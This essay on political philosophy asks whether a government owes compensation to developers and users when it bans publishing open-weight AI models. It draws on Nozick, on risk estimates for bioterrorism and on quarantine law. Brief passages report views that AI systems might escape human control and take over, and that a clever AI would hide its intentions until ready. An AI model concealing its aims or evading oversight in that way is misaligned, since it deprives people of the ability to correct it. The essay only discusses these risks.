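The choice of measure can decide whether a ban goes ahead. Suppose the neighbours value their extra safety at only $6,000. Under Nozick's rule they pay $4,000, stop the driver and come out $2,000 ahead. But the driver's full loss is $8,500, which is more than the ban is worth to the neighbours. A rule requiring full compensation would have prevented the ban. Nozick accepts the smaller payment because the driver was putting other people at risk. That seems a fair reason to pay him less than someone whose field another person wanted to use, but paying him less weakens the claim that requiring compensation prevents wasteful bans.

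Two more details matter for AI. The public may compensate in kind, which Nozick expects will often be cheaper. Compensation also depends on what the person can afford. Nozick says this about people whom the state stops from enforcing their own rights: it owes nothing to those who could buy a substitute without being disadvantaged by the expense. By the same reasoning, a millionaire with epilepsy should pay for his own taxis.

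### Roulette players and pay for giving things up

Nozick thinks it obvious that we owe nothing to someone we stop from playing Russian roulette on us. The player may enjoy the game and be worse off without it. But pointing a loaded revolver at strangers isn't part of a normal life, so without the game he still has everything that other people have. Nozick allows that the player should perhaps get some compensation in one far-fetched case, where the gun has 100,000 chambers and the game is the only enjoyment he could ever have.

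A different objection applies to a player who doesn't care for roulette and only threatens to play so that people will pay him to stop. Nozick argues that a productive exchange leaves the buyer better off than if the seller had nothing to do with her, as when she buys bread from a baker. Someone who pays a blackmailer to keep quiet only gets back to where she would have been if he didn't exist, and she would lose nothing if the law made such deals impossible and everybody knew it.

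Too many exchanges would count as unproductive under that test alone. A homeowner might pay a neighbour not to put up an ugly building on his own land, and she too would be better off if he didn't exist. But Nozick counts the deal as productive if the neighbour sincerely wants the building, because he gives something up by not building it. If he drew up the plans only to sell her his promise not to build, he gives up nothing and has no claim to be paid.

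The same reasoning limits how much a sincere person may charge. Nozick imagines a writer who discovers an embarrassing fact about someone that would help sell her book. She may ask him for the royalties she would lose by leaving it out, but not for the most he would pay for her silence. The limit is lower still for risky activities, because the person gets only compensation for disadvantage.

Under Nozick's principle, a developer couldn't announce the release of a dangerous model just to collect money for withdrawing it. A developer who did intend to release the model couldn't demand a share of the public's gain in safety either. If a country would pay $10 billion to prevent a release that would have earned the developer $50 million, the $10 billion would have no bearing on the compensation owed. Nozick adds that only the restricted person can sell his own restraint, so an open negotiation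 would let him charge a monopoly price.

The rule would be hard to apply, because developers who planned a release only for the payment would be unlikely to admit it. An official would have to look for evidence that a developer intended to release the model before any compensation was on offer, such as earlier releases or spending on documentation for outside users. Paying for every cancelled release without checking would encourage developers to plan releases just to be compensated for cancelling them.

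### Is publishing powerful weights a normal activity?

Under the first version of the principle, the answer depends on how the action is described. Millions of people do things that count as "publishing software", and every university is "sharing research" daily. Only a small number of organisations are capable of "training a model that can break into computer networks and publishing its weights".

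Most derivatives of open models are modified copies of models that anyone could already download, and publishing one adds much less risk than publishing a powerful new model. The large number of derivatives shows that a large community shares weights, but not that ordinary people need to release the most powerful models to live as others do.

The narrow description seems right here, because the first version compares someone who does an activity dangerously with others who do the same thing more safely. The driver with epilepsy wants to do what his neighbours do, and his condition makes that dangerous, whereas the danger of a powerful open model comes from the model itself, whoever publishes it. Even a careful developer with good intentions can't publish a hacking tool safely in the way that a healthy person can drive safely. So the first version gives developers no claim to compensation.

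This test has the awkward consequence that whether people are owed compensation can depend on when a ban is imposed. In 1900 almost nobody drove, so a ban on drivers with epilepsy would not have deprived them of a normal activity. A few decades later it would have been a serious hardship. If governments restrict a new technology early, it may never become normal, and then the people under the restriction never acquire a claim to compensation. That gives governments some reason to act before a practice spreads, which can be sensible, but it also makes the loss from an early ban look small when nobody yet knows how large it is.

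The second version is more generous because it compares the restricted person's life or work with the normal situation. But if the ban applies to everyone, a person without the weights is in the same position as his neighbours. Only someone who suffers more than others from the ban, or who had no decent alternative, falls below normal.

Nozick also discusses publishing the plans of banks' alarm systems, which is closer to open release than driving is. Harm follows only if someone else reads the plans and decides to commit a burglary. One principle he considers would protect acts that are harmless in themselves and only make other people's crimes easier. He thinks the clearest candidates for a ban are acts that seem to have no purpose except to help criminals, but he leaves the question open because his argument for the state doesn't depend on it. He later extends the duty to compensate to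 other precautions, such as curfews and gun control, but expressly excludes laws against publishing alarm plans.

Open weights have many purposes besides crime, so on the more protective reading a government might have no right to stop their publication, in which case it should lift the ban rather than pay compensation. But once the weights are public, the developer has done his part in any later harm and can't undo it. Nozick treats this as a reason to allow a ban when someone sets a dangerous process going. He doesn't say which consideration matters more when strangers' crimes are predictable but the publisher's motives are good. If a ban is legitimate, there is still the question of whether the government must pay compensation.

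### A hobbyist, a university laboratory and a large developer

A hobbyist who wanted to run the new model at home has a weak claim to compensation. Using AI is arguably now a normal part of life, but he can do most of it through a hosted service, and he can keep running the open models already in circulation. The taxi calculation applies to him too. If he would have spent $1,500 in a year on a graphics card and electricity, and a hosted service costs $600, he saves $900. Full compensation would also have to cover his lost privacy and independence, but Nozick's measure probably leaves them out, because most people who use AI don't own the model they use.

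Some users would have a stronger complaint. Someone who relies on an AI system to read documents aloud and has no reliable internet connection can't switch to a hosted service. If no older open model did the job, the ban would take away something that others have, and the public could compensate that person with a device or a connection instead of cash.

A **university laboratory** has a better claim to compensation, although this depends on what it wanted to do. If it hoped to study another developer's weights, it can argue that research is its normal work and that paid access to a model's answers is no substitute for looking inside the model. But academics have never had the weights of the best closed models, so a government could reply that lacking one more set leaves them in the normal situation for their profession.

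The claim is stronger for a laboratory that trained its own model and can't publish it. Academics get jobs and grants by publishing work that others can check, and a paper is much harder to check without the weights. Suppose the laboratory could solve this by opening a secure facility where visiting researchers examine the model, at a cost of $300,000 a year. If it would have spent $50,000 a year supporting a public release, it is owed $250,000 a year, or the use of a government facility. It is not owed compensation for the fame that the release might have brought, just as the driver is not owed the money he would have earned delivering parcels.

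A large developer is in almost the same position as Nozick's manufacturer. It loses what may have been its best strategy, but it can still sell access to the model, license it to selected customers or train a different one. Most companies have to settle for a second-best strategy, so the developer's claim to compensation fails even if the ban costs it a billion dollars. It could also absorb many of the losses that would cripple a laboratory. A small non-profit that exists only to publish models is closer to the person who loses his only way of earning a living.

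These results will strike some people as unfair to the large developer, which may have lost more than everyone else combined. They follow from measuring disadvantage rather than loss, so anyone who thinks large losses deserve compensation because of their size needs a different principle.

Nozick mentions an alternative that might avoid some bans. If the objection to an activity is that people couldn't pay for the harm they might do, a government could forbid it only to the uninsured. This would put poorer people at a disadvantage, and the cheapest way to compensate them would be to give them the insurance so that they could go ahead. Publicly funded insurance might suit a small laboratory whose model could cause limited damage, but not one whose model might help someone kill thousands of people, because money doesn't compensate the dead. Nozick also meant the idea for people who pose only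 normal dangers.

### Vague terms and a missing foundation

Nozick concedes that he has no theory of disadvantage, which Handfield calls a rather serious shortcoming because the argument for the state relies heavily on the concept. "Normal" is no clearer, since it could mean what most people have, what people in the same trade have, or what this person had last year. The choice between these meanings settled most of the cases above.

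A defender can say that many useful standards are vague. Courts decide what a reasonable driver would have done without a complete theory of reasonableness, and a person who can't reach a job or a shop is clearly at a disadvantage. A vague standard works well enough for driving, but less well for a new technology, where there is no settled idea of what people should be able to do.

Handfield also tries to support the objective measure by distinguishing two kinds of rights. Some, such as the right to a particular banknote, mainly bring benefits that money or a close substitute can replace. Others, such as freedom of movement, bring benefits that can't be replaced this way. Perhaps the public may use a standard rate of compensation for the first kind but must look at the individual for the second. Handfield then considers the objection that a person may say *his* benefits are not replaceable,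 even if other people's are. He admits that he has no fully satisfactory answer, though he doubits that anyone would be impressed by a debtor who refused to pay because he was sentimentally attached to his banknotes. A hobbyist who only wants answers that a hosted model can give is close to the debtor, but a researcher who needs the weights themselves can more plausibly say that a hosted model is no substitute.

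Nozick also never derives the principle from more basic ones. He says that it may follow from some, that he doesn't need to find them, and that he is "not completely comfortable" using a principle he has left unfinished. Critics replied that the principle rests on a confusion. Robert Holmes and Jeffrey Paul, in essays collected in *Reading Nozick* (1981), raised a dilemma that Nozick had anticipated. If the public has a right to stop the risky act, it owes nothing for exercising that right. If it has no such right, it shouldn't interfere, even if it pays.

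Nozick replies that there is a third possibility, a right to forbid the act only if one pays compensation. Such a right is possible, since governments have one when they take land for a road. But that doesn't show that the public has one over risky drivers or AI developers.

The best support for compensation is probably Nozick's remark about the harmless driver. The public bans all epileptics from driving because it can't tell which ones are dangerous. The safe drivers did nothing to create that ignorance, and everyone else benefits from the ban. This gives some reason to share the burden, and the same reason applies to honest users of an open model. It applies less well to the developer, because nobody is mistaking a safe publisher for a dangerous one. Criminals can use the weights once they are released, whoever published them.

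### Whether a justified act still creates a debt

The dilemma reflects a broader dispute about whether someone who rightly overrides another person's interests owes them anything for it. In Joel Feinberg's standard example from 1978, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Almost everybody agrees that he acted rightly and that he should pay for the furniture. Many philosophers conclude that the owner's right still held during the emergency, and that the hiker owes compensation because he *infringed* it, even though he had good reason to.

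Other philosophers deny that any right was overridden. John Oberdiek argued in a 2008 article on rights and necessity that rights have built-in exceptions, so the same act can conflict with a right in some circumstances and not in others. On that view, the owner never had a right to keep a freezing person out. The hiker may still owe money, but for another reason, such as the unfairness of saving himself at a stranger's expense. Similarly, a developer would never have had a right to publish a sufficiently dangerous AI model, and its claim to compensation would need some other basis.

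Nozick's position in this dispute is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reads his fourth chapter as weakening rights in general. Elsewhere in the book, people need an owner's consent to use what he has a right to, but in this chapter they seem to need only to compensate him, unless adequate compensation is impossible or impractical. The encyclopedia finds this hard to reconcile with Nozick's insistence that nobody may use a person as a means, since compensating someone restores his welfare but doesn't undo the wrong of using him. David Sobel suggested in 2012 that a rule of this kind could nevertheless help theories like Nozick's, which otherwise seem to forbid nearly every action, because nearly every action puts somebody at risk.

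The cabin case is only partly comparable to the driver's, however. Nozick warns against treating compensation under his principle as ordinary payment for crossing a boundary. The cabin's owner threatened nobody and should get the full value of his furniture, while the driver was a possible danger to others and gets only enough to remove his disadvantage. An AI developer is more like the driver in this respect.

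American law has a similar dispute. A private person who damages property in an emergency usually has to pay for it, as a shipowner did in *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910) after keeping a ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm. But officials who destroy property to save a town traditionally don't have to. Nozick's reasoning suggests nearly the opposite, because a large public can share a cost much more easily than one shipowner can.

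The question came up again after police in Texas did about $50,000 of damage to Vicki Baker's house in 2020 while trying to catch an armed fugitive. Baker had done nothing wrong. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that the Takings Clause didn't require payment, because the police had acted out of necessity. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in November 2024, but Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Neil Gorsuch called the question important and unresolved. Baker's claim is stronger than a developer's, since she posed no danger and lost something she already owned. If even her right to payment is unsettled, a developer can't expect much from the general idea that justified interference creates a duty to compensate.

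### When the people made safer are most of humanity

Nozick argues that those who impose a ban and gain security from it should pay the compensation. For a ban on a dangerous driver, they are the people who use the same roads, but for a ban on releasing an open model that might help someone start a pandemic, they are nearly everyone alive. If those eligible for compensation were owed $400 million in total and eight billion people shared the cost equally, each would owe five cents, which nobody could collect directly.

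A government can solve part of the problem by paying from taxes on behalf of its own citizens. But if the United States banned a release, Americans would pay for safety that Germans and Kenyans also enjoyed. Nozick may be unable to ask the foreigners to contribute, because in his next chapter he rejects the principle that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must do their share. One of his reasons is that others could then impose benefits on someone and demand payment. The foreigners didn't ask for the American ban, so on his theory the United States probably owes the whole amount.

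This distorts the test of whether a ban is worthwhile. Suppose a ban would require $400 million in compensation and provide safety worth $300 million to Americans and $2 billion to everyone else. The world would gain a great deal, but the United States, counting only the benefits to its own citizens, would refuse to pay. Governments could agree in advance to split the cost, though each would be tempted to let the others pay.

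The people who lose from a restriction are also made safer by it. A hobbyist who can't download the model is less likely to lose his savings to a criminal using it. Nozick doesn't subtract this kind of benefit from the driver's compensation, though the driver too is safer when other people with dangerous conditions stay off the road. Subtracting it seems reasonable when a ban covers everyone, and would eliminate many small claims. It would do less to reduce the claim of a laboratory that lost several years of work, because the laboratory's staff gain no more safety than anyone else.

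Nozick considers a public too poor to pay compensation. He says a village of subsistence farmers may still restrain a dangerous person, but it must give up enough that the restrained person ends up no more disadvantaged than everyone else. The countries now debating limits on open models are much richer than that village, and $400 million would be a small item in their budgets.

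## An estimate that open release could cost 100,000 lives a year

Nozick couldn't say how small a risk must be before imposing it wrongs nobody. Open-weight models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because publishing one might slightly endanger almost everyone alive. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so in most years such models might kill few people or none.

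### The arithmetic

The estimate concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. That threshold comes from Anthropic's safety policy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Greenblatt compared a world with open-weight models above this threshold to one in which nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards.

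Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He thinks the open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. Counting each death as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, which allows for wider economic damage, he puts the annual cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Publishing the weights, instead of offering the same models as closed services, would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output to offset that, and he doubts that it would.

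A 0.1-percentage-point rise in the chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, not the estimated 100,000. Greenblatt doesn't show how he gets the rest, but he says the harm has a heavy tail, meaning rare events far worse than the usual one make up much of the average. He also suggests that a few well-publicised attacks could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. The rows below the first use invented figures to show what could account for the difference.

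| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Average deaths if one happens | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.15% | 30 million | 45,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | about 100,000 |
| 0.15% | 67 million | about 100,000 |

The average could reach 67 million even if most of these pandemics were no worse than Covid, for example if nine in ten killed 30 million people and one in ten killed 400 million. The deadliest tenth would then account for about 60% of the average, so much of the estimate would depend on a kind of disaster that has never happened.

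In a population of eight billion, 100,000 deaths a year gives each person an average annual risk of about 1 in 80,000. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or about 1 in 6,700 people, and most people accept that risk because they also use the roads.

Greenblatt calls his estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are even slightly competent. One reader objected that terrorists could already do enormous damage by simpler means and mostly don't. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers lowers the risk substantially, but said it was hard to be confident that nobody competent would ever try. That is a good reason to think the risk is above zero, but only weak evidence that it is 0.1% rather than 0.01%.

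### Why he doesn't oppose release

Despite the estimate, Greenblatt thinks people who worry mainly about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against publishing such models. He puts the chance of a takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, at roughly 30%. Open weights help researchers outside the large companies study how to prevent this, and they let the public see what AI can do.

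He puts expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. If a year of open release reduced that number by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. He thinks, understandably, that the benefit could be larger. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and the same method could justify almost anything that helps safety research a little.

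He does not endorse release either. He describes it as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and says a company that published such a model without the approval of an impartial and legitimate third party would be acting aggressively. His view would also change if models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

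A reader pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt replied that he expected this to change, though he was uncertain. He conceded that the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. A government that restricted release could therefore preserve much of the benefit he cares about by requiring such access, which would also compensate the researchers in kind.

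### Waiting for a first small disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar practical conclusion because he predicts that the first AI-assisted disasters will be small and that governments will clamp down after them. In his view, early action is worth its political downsides only when acting at the first sign of trouble would be too late. He thinks criminal misuse doesn't meet this condition but AI takeover does, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

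He applies this reasoning even to bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a government to panic after the first AI-assisted attack that kills two people.

Alexander and Greenblatt could both be right about the numbers, because the typical attack can kill nobody even if the average death toll is very high. They disagree about whether a small attack will come before a large one. Alexander himself raises the best objection to his view, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI's help is still modest. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious attempts happen once every five years on average, and that AI takes two years to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying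 it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in those two years would be about 67%, or about 30% if AI also made attempts three times as frequent. Alexander expects more attempts, and he thinks hacking alone would alarm governments enough. His argument therefore depends on criminals' early attacks serving as a warning, which is likely for hacking but quite uncertain for biological attacks.

Open release also can't be undone, so a ban imposed after the first attack would not remove the model that the attacker used. Alexander could reply that this model would be only modestly dangerous and that the ban would stop its more dangerous successors, but the reply fails if the first dangerous model released is already highly dangerous.

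Waiting also shifts the burden from the developers and users who would lose something under an early ban to the victims of the first attack. Those victims would suffer so that other people could keep using open models, just as an early ban would restrict developers and users for the safety of strangers. Alexander admits that accepting such losses sounds callous, but he says of supporters of open weights that "we owe them the chance to try" to show that defenders can cope. If he is right, a government that waited for the supporters' sake would have a strong reason to compensate the first victims.

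### A laboratory test

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps amateurs comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

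Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

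The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because participants may not have known how to get the most from the models. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. On the other hand, the tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which real attackers would have to do.

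Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths assumes that a model already gives amateurs significant help, so the result doesn't refute it. In 2025 he thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, one of the models later used in the trial, was that capable. The trial should lower that figure. It also gives a rough sense of how much AI would have to help for his estimate to hold. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely and changed nothing else, it could add 0.1 points to the annual chance of a pandemic only if amateurs already had a 0.25% chance of causing one each year without AI. That seems high, given how rarely they have killed anyone. His estimate is more plausible for models that help far more than the mid-2025 models did, or that also persuade more people to try. The tested models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well help more.

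### Does release wrong the people at risk?

A ban on publishing a dangerous model takes away nothing the developer had a right to if publishing it would wrong the people it endangers. In that case, the public owes the developer no more than it owes a factory that must stop poisoning a river. If publishing would wrong nobody, the developer gives up a liberty for other people's safety and has at least an initial case for compensation. Philosophers disagree about when a risk wrongs the person who bears it, and a tiny risk to billions of people is a hard case for most of their theories.

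The simplest approach is to compare expected harm with expected benefit and permit whatever does more good than harm. A 1 in 80,000 risk of death for each of eight billion people then counts the same as 100,000 certain deaths. On Greenblatt's figures, release fails this test without his argument about takeover and passes with it, so the result depends almost entirely on the least certain number in the calculation.

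People who reason this way have no special reason to compensate the losers. A ban passes the usual economic test if those who gain *could* compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never do. On this view, payment is worthwhile only if it has good effects. It might make developers more willing to report a dangerous ability, or make officials think harder before imposing a broad ban. This reasoning could therefore support paying a developer that had no moral claim or refusing to pay one that did.

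### Contractualism before and after the outcome

T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of adding up. In his contractualist theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and an objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint as serious as his.

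Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after its outcome. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains the dispute with a case about air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being badly injured by a falling aircraft part. Contractualists who take the *ex ante* view consider each person's chances before anyone knows who will be hit, so they give each person only a tiny complaint, which the benefits to passengers easily outweigh. Those who take the *ex post* view consider the expected outcomes, in which about ten people are seriously injured and each injury is worse than having to give up flying. Scanlon originally defended an ex post view. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is a leading defence of the ex ante view.

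The **ex ante** view supports publishing open models. If a death is valued at $1 million to $10 million, a 1 in 80,000 annual risk of death costs each person about $12.50 to $125 a year. If burdens could be compared in money, a hobbyist who would lose $200 a year from a ban would have a stronger objection to the ban than anyone would have to release, even though the total expected damage from release might be $1 trillion a year. Release would then wrong nobody, and a developer barred from publishing could claim to have given up a real liberty.

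That is hard to accept when the total is so large. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, raises nearly the opposite worry, that a fully ex ante contractualism may be difficult to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. The two give the same result when the same people share the benefits and risks equally, but they differ when some people bear a risk for others' benefit, such as a farmer who has no computer but could still die in a pandemic.

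An ex post contractualist seems bound to forbid release, because going without an open model is far less bad for anyone than dying. But the ex post objection applies only if harm is foreseeable, and Endörfer defines this in two ways that he treats as equivalent. A harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people faces roughly a 1/*n* chance of it, or if it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. The aircraft parts case meets both tests, because the expected number of injuries is ten and the accidents are separate, so someone will almost certainly be hurt.

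Most of the estimated deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic that would kill millions of people. The estimate implies a personal risk of 1 in 80,000, which is 100,000 times the 1/*n* threshold of one in eight billion. Yet on Greenblatt's figures, there is more than a 99% chance each year that open models cause no such pandemic, so it isn't nearly certain that anyone will die in one. The ex post argument depends on being sure that there will be a victim, which suggests that near-certainty is a better test than the 1/*n* threshold. If that is right, the argument is weak against the pandemic risk, and those deaths must be discounted by their probability. The argument is stronger against ordinary crime, because hackers already use open models and somebody will almost certainly suffer serious harm.

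### Who would owe compensation if release went ahead

Endörfer thinks compensation can make a risky practice acceptable to an ex post contractualist. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for an injury from a falling aircraft part. An airline could promise that sum to each victim or give everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance. The two schemes have the same expected value, so an ex ante contractualist can't explain why a farmer who loses an arm should get more than his 50 cents, a result Endörfer calls callous. He argues that fear and dislike of gambling can't justify the $500,000 on the ex ante view, because a slightly larger advance payment would cover them. A duty to help the injured farmer doesn't solve the problem either. If the duty is generous enough to replace the $500,000, the ex post contractualist can also permit flying, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.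 If it covers only emergency care, the farmer still gets far too little.

No developer could promise to compensate for the deaths from a pandemic. Paying $1 million for each of 30 million deaths would take $30 trillion, about a quarter of what the world produces in a year.

The estimate affects how much a developer loses from a ban. If publishers of dangerous models had to insure the people they endangered, the fair premium on Greenblatt's figures would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year for all publishers combined, far more than open-weight developers could earn. A developer that had to pay its share would not have published, so it would lose nothing from the ban. But each developer's share should reflect only the risk its own model adds. If ten similar models are already public, the eleventh may add very little risk. Its developer would then owe only a small premium and would lose something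 if it were prevented from publishing.

### A right against risk

Some philosophers start from rights instead. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) argues that everyone has a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them. One objection is that driving to work would then violate the rights of everyone on the route. Holm discusses two replies in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. The first is that only risks above a threshold violate rights. The second is that rights aren't absolute, so people may sometimes override them but must then compensate.

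McCarthy takes the second way. He thinks a person may impose a risk if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on those exposed, and that greater risks require a greater good. An ordinary drive needs very little justification, while exposing a stranger to strong radiation could hardly ever be justified. McCarthy builds on the work on rights of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who resisted a right against all risks, partly because driving past someone would then infringe that person's rights. She also considered and rejected a right against high risks only.

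McCarthy argues against a threshold with the example of a man who wants to get rid of a dangerous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million chance. If only the neighbour's risk is high enough to infringe a right, nobody has a rights-based complaint about the river, even though it carries one expected death and the pond almost none. McCarthy thinks that if the pond is wrong, the river must be wrong too, and that the rights of the million people somehow combine. He admits that nobody has a clear theory of how.

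A sliding scale seems better than a threshold, as the estimate for open release shows. If a risk of 1 in 100,000 counted as high, as McCarthy supposes for the sake of argument, then Greenblatt's figure of 1 in 80,000 would mean that open release just infringes everyone's rights. But his stated figures actually work out to 30,000 deaths, or 1 in 270,000, which is too low to infringe anyone's rights. It would be strange if eight billion people gained or lost a right because of a discrepancy in his arithmetic.

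McCarthy's theory is unfavourable to a developer that wants compensation. He holds that people may use proportionate force against someone who impermissibly puts them at risk, and he would let a government punish such a person on similar grounds. If the benefits of a release don't sufficiently outweigh its risks, a ban is a form of defence and the government owes the developer nothing. If they do, the developer may publish and the government should let it, but the developer should compensate anyone its model harms. A justified ban would therefore rarely call for compensation. The most likely exception is a ban that goes further than necessary. Greenblatt thinks serious checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the biological risk at this level of ability. If a government could have arranged those checks quickly but chose a permanent ban instead, the developer would have a good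 complaint about the extra restriction.

John Oberdiek gives a different account of why imposing a risk can be wrong. He thinks a risk can wrong people who never suffer the harm, because it limits their autonomy by closing off safe ways to live. A hidden trap on a path does this even to a walker who happens to miss it. The risk of a pandemic from open models is unusually hard to avoid. But a risk of 1 in 80,000 changes hardly anyone's plans, and it isn't clear that it limits autonomy in any important way.

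Smith (2024), in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, distinguishes risk as probability from risk as normalcy. A danger is serious in the second sense, roughly, if the harm could happen without anything abnormal happening. It would be highly abnormal for an amateur to start a pandemic, but not for a criminal to use a free tool for fraud. A right against risk in this sense would protect people more firmly from fraud than from mass death, so normalcy can't be the only thing that matters when the possible harm is this large.

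### When the harm needs someone else's crime

McCarthy's examples mostly involve people who create a danger themselves, whereas a developer that publishes weights harms nobody unless someone else decides to commit a crime. In the expected-harm calculation, that person's decision affects only the probability of harm, and their guilt doesn't reduce the expected harm of the release. Many people believe the criminal's role should make a moral difference. A man who deliberately starts an epidemic is clearly more to blame than a company whose model he used.

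McCarthy's article comes closest to this in its discussion of intention. A Sunday drive may put a stranger at the same one-in-a-million risk as a game of Russian roulette with a million chambers, yet most people condemn only the game. He suggests that this is because the player intends something bad for the stranger, while the driver only foresees a risk. A developer with honest motives is like the driver, which makes release easier to justify, but the risk still counts against it.

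A contractualist would compare general principles. A rule against publishing anything a criminal might use would forbid chemistry textbooks and street maps, and almost everyone could reasonably reject it. A narrower rule might forbid publishing a tool that greatly helps amateurs commit mass murder if most honest users could get the same benefits through a controlled service. Far fewer people would have a good objection to that rule, except perhaps researchers or users for whom the controlled service doesn't work. They would have a reason to ask for an exemption or compensation in kind.

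In the English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp and damaged a yacht while their supervising officers slept. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable even though the offenders had chosen to cause the damage. Lord Reid reasoned that a later crime doesn't end the first party's responsibility if the crime was very likely to happen. By that standard, a developer might share responsibility for the hacking that follows a release, because hacking is nearly certain. A pandemic would be much less likely, but a duty to take care can reasonably depend on the size of a disaster as well as its probability.

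A developer can be partly responsible for a criminal's acts. The less responsible it is, the more a ban resembles restricting an innocent party to stop someone else's crime, and the stronger the case for sharing the ban's cost. The developer's case is weaker if it knew that its model would substantially help killers and published no evidence that the benefits were worth it.

These arguments don't imply that honest users have wronged anyone. A hobbyist who summarises his letters with an open model puts nobody at risk of a pandemic. But if the developer had no right to publish the model, the hobbyist had no right to receive it from the developer, because he could have had it only through an act that wronged other people. If publication would have wronged nobody, he has lost the chance of a gift for the sake of public safety. That gives him a reason to ask for help but not a right to the gift.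 Someone who must stop using a copy he already has loses a liberty of his own, and the government would need a better reason to refuse him compensation than the danger posed by other people's use.

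## Quarantine of people who may not be infected

Governments have restricted harmless people to protect the public for centuries, most often to control disease. Isolation separates people who have an infectious disease from everyone else, while quarantine separates people who were exposed to it and may or may not be infected. Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues (2017), in *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health*, describe how Sierra Leone confined an entire village of 1,000 people for three weeks after one woman died during the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–15. They consider quarantine harder to justify than isolation because it restricts people who may be healthy and keeps them close to others who may be ill.

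The second problem arose on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* in February 2020. By the end of a 14-day quarantine in a Japanese port, more than 600 people on board had tested positive for the new coronavirus, and some had probably caught it during the quarantine. Passengers stayed in their cabins, while crew members shared rooms and bathrooms.

Quarantine is the closest well-studied parallel to a restriction on open models. Most people in quarantine turn out not to be infected, but officials can't tell in advance who is, and nearly all the benefit goes to people outside quarantine. A ban on publishing model weights likewise restricts many honest users to stop a few criminals.

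### Holm's case for compensation

The bioethicist Søren Holm set out a general argument for compensation in 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading. He assumes that the measure is justified and competently run, and that victims of negligence have a separate remedy. He therefore asks what a developer would ask after conceding that a ban was right. He tests his answer on five kinds of measure.

| Measure | Typical losses |
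| --- | --- |
| Isolation of infected people | Wages, sometimes the job itself |
| Quarantine of possibly infected people | The same, plus a risk of catching the disease from others in quarantine |
| Recommended but voluntary distancing | Wages or the job, for people who follow the advice |
| Special hospital rules for healthy carriers of resistant bacteria | Confinement to one room, the last appointment of the day, stigma |
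| Vaccination | Very rarely, a serious injury |

When Holm wrote, few countries covered these losses well. Of 62 countries with compulsory vaccination, only seven, all of them rich, compensated people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. Payment for quarantine was rarer and mostly followed a bad outbreak. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, Canada paid quarantined full-time workers 400 Canadian dollars a week and part-time workers 200, up to a total of 6,000. South Korea supplied food during the 2015 MERS outbreak and later paid households according to their size.

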